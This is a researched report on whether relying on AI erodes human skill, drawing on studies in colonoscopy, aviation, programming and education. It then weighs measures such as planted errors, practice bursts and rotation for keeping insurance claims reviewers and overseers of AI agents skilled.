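Losing a skill is different from responding slowly to alarms, since a nurse who responds slowly may still know exactly how to treat the patient. The word "deskilling" often covers three problems. A person can lose an ability through disuse, as when a claims reviewer who hasn't checked an ordinary claim for two years forgets which documents to compare. A person can also rely on a system while it is there and check less carefully as a result. And a newcomer may never acquire the ability, because software now does the work that earlier staff learned from. Berzin and Topol call this "never-skilling", according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. They also warn of "mis-skilling", in which people learn bad habits from a system's wrong advice.

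If an office's reviewers handled only escalated claims, the main risks would be disuse among experienced staff, who would rarely practise on ordinary claims, and never-skilling among new staff, who might not learn to decide them at all. Reviewers would have less opportunity to rely on the system, because it escalates the claims it can't decide, but they might rely on its provisional answer if they saw it before judging the claim themselves.

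Most research on AI and skill concerns a different arrangement, in which people work on every case with an AI assistant. This research mainly tests leaning and never-skilling. Study length also matters, since a drop in performance after 15 minutes with a chatbot can't be due to disuse.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared procedures done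 without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

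*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics objected that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The obvious difference is age, because the doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. But to explain the whole fall in detection, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. The fall in detection also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

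The doctors' workload changed too. Budzyń and colleagues counted 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried because of the extra patients. Or they may have been no busier than before, since they had fewer screening patients, but the people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

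Some of the study's other figures make deskilling less convincing as the whole explanation. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. Haste or healthier patients would lower the rate both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about six per 100 procedures. Roughly two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. An unusually good three months for a few doctors before the AI arrived could account for part of that.

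If the doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they still performed at least four-fifths as many diagnostic colonoscopies without AI as before. Relying on the AI is a more plausible reason. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

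### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

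| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with over 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors performed the procedures, because those with high detection rates performed most of them in the last phase.

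The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not very precise. Its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A true loss of two to five points would therefore fit both the Norwegian and the Polish results, if the two measures are comparable. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any loss may have involved small growths, which the Norwegian trial could have missed.

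Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a habit of relying on AI better than a lasting loss of ability.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, during which half of its examination rooms had AI. The study analysed 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors whose detection rates had been at least 25 per cent before AI was introduced got better at working without it, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

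Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study left out beginners. Still, the Norwegian and Japanese studies each analysed more procedures than the Polish one, and neither found a decline. The Polish result is weak evidence that doctors lose lasting ability within months, but it is a good reason to keep measuring what they can do without AI.

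### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots come closer to the operators Bainbridge described, because the autopilot does most of the routine flying and returns control to them when it can't continue. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Inside Science, the researchers could turn off the autopilot, so that pilots steered by hand while following the computer's instructions. They could also turn off the flight director, which gives those instructions, or shut off everything, so that pilots had to remember where they were and work out where they should be going.

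The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as recognising that an instrument had failed. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner described building and updating a mental picture of that position as "flat-out intellectual work". The study concluded that how well pilots retain these skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation is flying.

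Research from the 1970s similarly found that pilots who took breaks from flying largely kept well-learned control skills, but within months became much worse at recalling procedures, making calculations and keeping track of their position. This is evidence that these mental skills fade with disuse, which is worrying for claims reviewers because their work consists almost entirely of such thinking.

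The simulator study is weaker evidence of skill loss because Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots and no comparison group that had kept flying by hand. Finding your position without a map is also harder than following one, even for someone who practices regularly. The study therefore shows which tasks pilots now find difficult, but not how much ability they have lost.

Hand-flying skills may also decline with disuse. *Flying the needles*, a later study of airline pilots cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), reports that flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. A pilot may therefore become less precise but keep enough control to fly safely.

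### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigator, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and their inputs destabilised the aircraft.

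The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the copilots did not recover from the stall or call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA wrote that failed attempts to understand the situation and a breakdown in cooperation led to the "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The copilots' difficulty in working out what was happening resembles the weakness that Casner and colleagues later found in the simulator.

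But neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They may never have had the skill they needed, so the accident is at least as much an example of never-skilling as of skill lost through disuse. According to the BEA, as quoted by FlightGlobal, shock at the autopilot's disconnection also helps explain the excessive inputs. A direct display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, would have helped the copilots recognise the stall, but the cockpit had none.

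One accident can show that handing control back suddenly is dangerous when the crew doesn't understand the situation and hasn't practised for it. We can't tell from it how often other crews cope, or whether these copilots would have saved the aircraft if they had spent more time flying by hand.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Randomised trials provide evidence of never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and where the errors are.

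Anthropic reported that in its trial, programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI may have done better on these questions because they had made more errors and had to fix them.

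Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI by how they had used it.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
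| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, close to the average for programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn, provided they do some of the thinking. But the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able.

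The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and Shen and Tamkin eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to keep the comparison valid.

More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so even experienced people can fail to acquire a new skill. This matters in an office where new kinds of claim keep arriving. If reviewers let an assistant work out each new kind for them, they may have no skill of their own to rely on when the assistant is wrong.

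### When the answers stop coming

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people on fractions, a skill most of them already had. Some had an AI assistant that had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group solved 57 per cent of those three, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had the assistant. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed more weak participants from the group without AI, since those with AI could get the answers from the assistant.

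A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, avoided this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap was smaller, at 71 per cent against 77. The table shows the results by how people said they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used it mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
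| Had it but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People who mainly wanted answers had done about as well as the others on the first test, but may still have differed in motivation. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget fractions. These people had missed some practice and perhaps got used to quick answers, so their poorer results are closer to reliance on the assistant than to a lasting loss of skill. In an organisation, people may therefore perform worst just after an assistant fails.

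People's work with AI is also a poor measure of what they can do alone. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Predictions based on the period with help overestimated how well AI users would do alone. A claims office could likewise overestimate its reviewers' ability if it counted only the correct decisions they made with the system's advice.

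*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. In another trial, of about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse on a later exam than those with no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

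Fan also describes records from an online learning platform covering 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve. They then did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, and better on unsupervised ones. The records don't show which students used AI, but they suggest the pattern from the trials may also occur in ordinary study.

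Unlike the students, who could get answers to the hard parts of their work, a new claims reviewer who saw only escalated cases would have to do the hard parts alone and would never see the easy ones. Trials with chatbots therefore don't test whether such a reviewer, like a trainee radiologist who saw only abnormal X-rays, would fail to learn what normal cases look like.

### Skills that improve with assistance

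Several studies have found that AI help leaves people better at working alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. They report that the session raised scores by about one standard deviation for students without AI, and by about a quarter of a standard deviation more for students with it. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, but when Contractor and Reyes excluded rule-breakers in various ways, a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations remained.

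Fan notes that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the assistant to explain things, and that students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding with empathy themselves while an AI assessed their attempts and gave advice, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

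Training with AI can improve physical skills too. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a comparison group in three sessions without the guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors and used past records.

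These results are good evidence that working with AI doesn't inevitably make people less skilled, as is the case of the call-centre workers who learned faster by following an assistant's suggestions. But in all these cases the person still worked on the task and got advice or feedback on it. When software clears an ordinary claim, no reviewer works on it or finds out how the software decided, so reviewers can't learn anything from it. Both the benefits of assistance and the harms of chatbots are therefore weak evidence about the effects of exception-only work.

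*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that is closer to a reviewer's task, because participants had to check whether claims were true. AI helped them while they used it, but their accuracy before they got help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over several weeks. However, participants still saw the cases that the AI helped with.

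The last column of the table compares each study with the work of an experienced reviewer who has handled only escalated cases for months. The pilots are the closest match because automation took over their routine work and the tasks they found hardest most resembled a reviewer's.

| Study | Design | Task | Length | Performance without the system | Closeness to exception-only review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
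| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, no comparison group | Colonoscopy | Three months each side | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Low: doctors still saw every patient |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Same doctors before, during and after AI | Colonoscopy | November 2021 to June 2025 | No significant change | Low: doctors still saw every patient |
| Okumura and colleagues | Observational, matched patients | Colonoscopy | Three years | No decline, and strong detectors improved | Low: doctors still saw every patient |
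| Casner and colleagues | Simulator test, no earlier baseline | Flying an airliner | One test of working pilots | Control mostly intact, more trouble keeping track of the situation | Moderate: automation does the routine work, but pilots watch it |
| Air France 447 | One accident | Flying after the autopilot disconnected | Minutes | Crew lost control | Low: sudden emergency, missing training |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised | Learning a programming library | About an hour | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% without AI | Low: AI could do the hard parts |
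| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Randomised | Fractions | 15 minutes | Solved 71%, against 77% without AI | Low: too short for disuse |
| Chatbot study trial in Fan | Randomised | Studying | Test after 45 days | 11 points lower | Low: learners, with AI available throughout |
| Contractor and Reyes | Randomised | Studying | One week | Higher scores, with a smaller gain after a week | Low: learners, with AI as a tutor |
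| Claim-checking study in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* | Repeated sessions | Judging whether claims are true | Several weeks | Accuracy just after using AI declined | Moderate: similar task, but AI helped with cases people still saw |

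## Models and trials of ways to keep reviewers in practice

In the learning-theory models, the expert's answers never get worse, so practice has no value. In some recent models from economics and operations research, skill rises with use and falls without it. These models help an organisation weigh the benefits and downsides of practice, but nobody has good measurements of the learning and forgetting rates they rely on.

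### A firm that chooses how much practice to give

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI usually does a task better than its worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do it alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, h, which is the share of the work it routes through the worker instead of leaving to the AI. The worker's skill, s, and the AI's capability, α, are both the share of tasks done correctly, and π is the chance that the AI fails. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, their skill in the next period is

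s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. With no engagement, the part in square brackets is −γ and skill falls. With full engagement it is φπ and skill rises. Skill stays the same when h = γ/(φπ + γ).

In one of their numerical examples, α is 0.5, π is 0.45, φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, so the firm has to route 57 per cent of the work through a worker to maintain that worker's skill. Skill that starts at 0.3 drops to 0.267 in one period without engagement and rises to 0.325 with full engagement. Full engagement lowers the firm's current output by about 1.3 per cent, because the worker does some of the work less well than the AI would.

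The firm benefits later, when the AI fails and a more skilled worker takes over, but it also has to pay that worker a higher wage. In this example, the better fallback is worth 0.070 in units of revenue, slightly less than the combined cost of the higher wage (0.052) and the lost output (0.020). The firm therefore lets the worker's skill decline. It fully engages only workers whose skill starts below about 0.22, and it doesn't engage those who start above 0.29 at all, because it only wants to pay for a skill of about 0.25.

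A firm has even less reason to provide practice if workers can take their skill to a competitor. Singh and colleagues prove that if workers care little about what a job teaches them, competing firms provide no more practice than a firm whose workers can't leave, and often less. In one example with two identical firms, one engages its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other doesn't engage them at all and earns 7.73, because it can later hire people the first firm trained. The result can reverse if workers care a lot about learning, because firms then offer practice to attract them.

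The formula also implies that people need more practice as the AI gets more reliable. Bauer (2026) applies it with illustrative values in *The Institutional Window*. The engagement share comes to 75 per cent for software development, where the AI is assumed to fail 30 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent for radiology, where it is assumed to fail 10 per cent of the time. These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn only through the AI's failures. Singh and colleagues also consider other patterns of learning. If people learn from working alongside a properly functioning AI, the share in the numerical example is 37.5 per cent however reliable the AI is. A claims office would therefore need to know whether its reviewers learn anything from claims the system gets right.

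The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill. It therefore can't describe an experienced reviewer who starts out better than the system and loses skill through lack of practice, the case that worried Bainbridge.

### Deciding where a review helps most

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models an organisation that can carry out only one review per period. Four cases arrive each period, and each needs correct work at three stages, such as a technical assessment and a compliance check. Each stage has its own AI and specialist. The AIs start with an error rate of 40 per cent, which can fall to 25 and then 10 per cent. The specialists start by correcting 40 per cent of the AI errors they review, which can rise to 65 and then 90 per cent. Each review has a 25 per cent chance of moving the specialist up a level, and each successful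 correction has an 80 per cent chance of moving the AI up a level.

Without a review, the organisation gets an average of 4 × 0.6³ = 0.864 cases completely right in the first of two periods. If it reviews one case at stage A, there is a 16 per cent chance that the AI has made an error and the specialist corrects it. The other two stages are both right 36 per cent of the time, so the review adds 0.058 correct cases. It also uses up the equivalent of 0.083 correct cases, so its immediate effect is a net loss of about 0.026. The table shows the possible situations in the second period.

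| After the review at stage A | Chance | Correct cases in period two without a review | Best place for the next review | Correct cases it adds, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improves | 65.4% | 0.864 | Any stage | 0.058 |
| Only the specialist improves | 21.8% | 0.864 | Stage A | 0.094 |
| Only the AI improves | 9.6% | 1.080 | Stage B or C | 0.072 |
| Both improve | 3.2% | 1.080 | Stage B or C | 0.072 |

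The AI has a 12.8 per cent chance of improving, which would add 0.216 correct cases in every later period. The expected gain in the second period alone is 0.028 cases, enough to offset the loss. If the specialist improves, the next review at stage A immediately adds more correct cases than it loses.

Over 30 periods, the best policy produces 29.15 correct cases after discounting and subtracting the cost of reviews, compared with 26.30 if the organisation picks stages at random. Sending the review to the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaking ties in favour of the more capable specialist, does almost as well as the best policy. Human practice is valuable here largely because better specialists teach the AI faster. When Heydari stopped the AIs from learning, adjusting the reviews to the specialists' progress was hardly better than following the best fixed schedule.

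The organisation can also use the rule to decide when to stop reviews. Once every AI is right 90 per cent of the time, even the best specialist adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.073 correct cases per review, which is less than the cost. But nobody in this model forgets, so the specialists would be just as good if an AI later got worse. If they did forget, the organisation would also have to count the skill it loses by stopping.

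### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Even skilled reviewers may stop checking carefully if the system is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they show that as AI errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay more to keep people vigilant. The organisation may then delay using AI, accept occasional failures or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

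*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version. In its model, a reviewer sees the AI's answer and can submit it unchanged or put effort into checking it. If the organisation pays a bonus for each correct answer, checking raises the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the bonus needed to get a given level of effort is proportional to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate.

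Suppose full attention to a claim costs a reviewer the equivalent of £1, the chance of catching an error is proportional to effort, and the cost of effort is proportional to effort squared. To get half of full effort, the office must offer £10 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, £100 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time and £1,000 if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the office's cost grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

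They propose planting errors and paying reviewers to find them. If 5 per cent of claims contain a planted error and the reviewer earns £20 for each one found, the reviewer makes the same effort however good the AI is, at an average cost of 50p per claim plus the cost of creating the planted claims. The result comes from theory and simulation, with no trial on people. The model assumes reviewers cannot be fined and does not account for professional pride.

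In the claims office, this problem would affect audits of cleared claims more than reviews of escalated ones. An auditor who sees the system's decisions can be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always agreeing, whereas the system is unsure about the claims it escalates. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that oversight is cheaper when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

### Sending people ordinary cases

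The most direct way to give reviewers practice on ordinary cases is to send them some at random. Nash and colleagues suggest this for radiologists, but nobody appears to have run a trial to see whether it preserves skill.

Suppose the insurance office sends 1 per cent of its 99,000 cleared claims to reviewers. That adds 990 claims to the 1,000 escalated ones. At twelve minutes a claim, the reviewers' work roughly doubles, from 200 to 398 hours a month. If nearly all the added claims are ordinary, the ordinary share of the queue rises from 60 per cent (600 of the 1,000 escalated claims) to about 80 per cent.

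A fixed percentage of cleared claims is a poor way to set the amount of practice. Once the office has grown tenfold and its escalation rate has halved, 1 per cent of cleared claims is 9,950 a month, about twice the number of escalated claims. The office could instead decide how many ordinary claims each reviewer needs. Without added practice, its 25 reviewers would each see 60 a month, down from 120 before the growth. Returning to 120 would take 1,500 cleared claims a month, which is 0.15 per cent of those cleared but would add 30 per cent to the reviewers' work.

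Some of this work may not be extra, because the same claims can serve as an audit sample. But adding random claims would lower the share of faulty claims in the original office's queue from 10 to about 5 per cent, which could make reviewers miss more of the faulty ones. Reviewers also won't find out whether they judged an ordinary claim correctly unless someone else works through it too.

### Planting cases with known answers

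Planted cases solve the feedback problem because the organisation knows the right answer. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that a screener who detects the item learns at once that it was fictitious, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get and measures how well they do.

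In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Each student did two parts, in either order. Both parts had 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T, and one part also had 50 practice displays. For about half the students, the practice displays all contained a T and appeared at random points. The others got their practice displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. All the students learned after each practice display whether they had been right.

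Both kinds of practice helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. The students took about 3.0 seconds to decide that a display had no T, up from 2.8. The improvement required 20 per cent more displays, and it came in a letter-finding task, which is much simpler than judging a claim.

In later experiments from the same research, students searched for two different letters, and the practice helped most with the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. The benefit seems to have come from the impression that the target was common, since feedback alone didn't explain it. An office could therefore plant old frauds to help its reviewers catch similar ones, but it can't plant a new kind of fraud that nobody has noticed yet.

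Planted faults would probably be most useful in audits of cleared claims, where real faults are rarest. An audit of 3,000 claims contains about three faulty ones. Adding 330 planted faults would raise the share of faulty claims to 10 per cent and add 66 hours to the 600 the audit already takes. The office would have to remove the planted claims before payment. It would also have to keep them out of the system's training data, or the system would learn that faults are far more common than they are.

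Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases are a better use of time than having two people check everything. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. Chen and Howe simulated this with seven pairs of volunteers who looked for targets in noisy images, 4 per cent of which contained one. In the alternative, only one person searched each image, which left room for extra images with planted targets and feedback. The planted targets raised the overall prevalence to 44 per cent.

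With planted targets, people found more real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. Their d′ didn't convincingly improve, either with letters or with shapes that looked more like tumours. In the experiment with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial. Their study was small, and it compared planted cases with a second reader, so planted cases might still help an office where only one person looks at each claim.

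### Bursts of practice

An organisation can present the practice cases in short bursts instead of spreading them out. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays, 2 per cent of them with a weapon, and got no feedback. At ten points they also searched 40 practice bags, half of them with a weapon, and were told the right answers. They then missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than in the practice ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so d′ stayed about the same. In later studies with cervical cancer screeners and airport staff, bursts improved d′ as well.

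Bursts probably work because people use them to estimate how common targets are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* points out that people got feedback only during the bursts, which encouraged them to expect just as many targets afterwards. The effect doesn't seem to depend on misleading people. Chen and Howe told their volunteers exactly why they had added targets, and the volunteers' criterion still shifted.

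Bursts of practice take a lot of reviewers' time because the effect wears off within a few dozen cases. Wolfe's experiment used 400 practice bags for every 1,000 real ones. At that rate, each of the office's five reviewers would spend 16 hours a month on 80 practice claims, on top of their usual 200 claims. They would also need a burst every few days, since they handle only about ten claims a day.

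These experiments deal with people who see too few problems. The equivalent remedy for a reviewer who sees only escalated claims would be a burst of mostly sound claims with feedback, but none of these studies tested it.

### Working without the system

Temporarily returning a task to a person is the remedy closest to ordinary practice. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they also had to notice when that system failed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A third group left it to the automated system throughout.

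Everyone was poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with the automated system. Both groups that did ten minutes of manual work noticed significantly more failures afterward. This practice took a modest share of the time, one-ninth of the total on a single task, and the version that singled out poor performers would take less if some people didn't need the practice. In the claims office, one-ninth of the reviewers' time is about 22 hours a month, enough to review 110 claims.

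But Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people noticed failures within an hour and a half, not whether they kept a skill for a year. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment in a list of studies that it credits with several benefits, including maintaining skills, which this experiment did not measure. Ten minutes of manual work may have revived people's attention or reminded them what normal engine readings look like, and they had hardly had time to forget how to do the task.

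Some organisations already require people to do some work without AI. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces where people must handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use AI, and report that Shell requires new employees to frame a problem before turning to AI. These rules are aimed mainly at newcomers, who might otherwise never learn the skill.

Simulators let people practise situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A claims office could build a simple one from closed files whose outcomes it knows, including ordinary claims, old frauds and a day when the system is down. Ten files a month would take each reviewer about two hours, or 5 per cent of their 40 hours of review. Reviewers would get reliable feedback, but they would know that no customer was waiting, and old files can't prepare them for new kinds of claim.

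Rotation would give reviewers turns at handling the full range of claims. The office could hire a sixth reviewer, increasing staffing by 20 per cent, and have one person at a time work on 200 claims drawn from everything that arrives. If turns last a month, each reviewer goes five months between them. That may be too long, since pilots who took breaks from flying became much worse at recalling procedures within months. Having each reviewer handle the full range one day in six would require the same staffing and leave much shorter gaps. There seems to be no trial of either rotation or simulators for reviewers who handle only exceptions, so an office would have to guess the interval and test its staff to see whether it was right.

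### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose a broader set of measures for people who supervise AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to do it, and that developers and employers should treat this as seriously as the agents' capabilities. The work is a position paper that collects ideas from earlier research, and it doesn't test the proposals together.

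Several proposals would make reviewers think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Others would save reviewers' attention for decisions that need it, for example by having the agent finish a coherent piece of work and present all its changes together, or by having software check anything that doesn't require judgment.

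Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do their underlying job without AI. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error might need a break, a different task or more training. They would remove targets that reward speed and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

One proposal is to monitor reviewers for signs that they may have stopped paying attention, such as approving just as many actions in less and less time or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers might also learn to meet the measure without checking more carefully, for example by leaving a file open for longer. Planted errors would be a better test, as with the code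 reviewers on GitHub.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that agents are more demanding, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission as it goes. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and short studies, which can't establish what happens after people have supervised agents for years.

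### When practice isn't worth the time

Practice could be a waste if the system is reliably better than the person. Heydari cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than AI combined with people. If the same is true of escalated claims, the office would do better to let the system decide them and keep only enough people for audits and emergencies.

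These studies are weaker evidence against practice itself, because the person in them could make the final answer worse. A reviewer can practise on a cleared claim without being able to change the decision. If they disagree with the system, a colleague can recheck the claim. Practice then takes time but need not reduce accuracy, unlike engagement in Singh and colleagues' model.

Practice is worth the reviewers' time if it prevents enough errors. If a review costs £10 and an error £1,000, sending reviewers 990 ordinary claims a month for practice costs £9,900. To cover that cost, the practice has to prevent ten errors a month among 1,000 escalated claims, lowering the error rate by one percentage point. In the larger office, 1,500 practice claims cost £15,000 and have to prevent 15 errors among 5,000 escalated claims, or 0.3 percentage points. Any errors reviewers find in the practice claims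 also count towards these totals.

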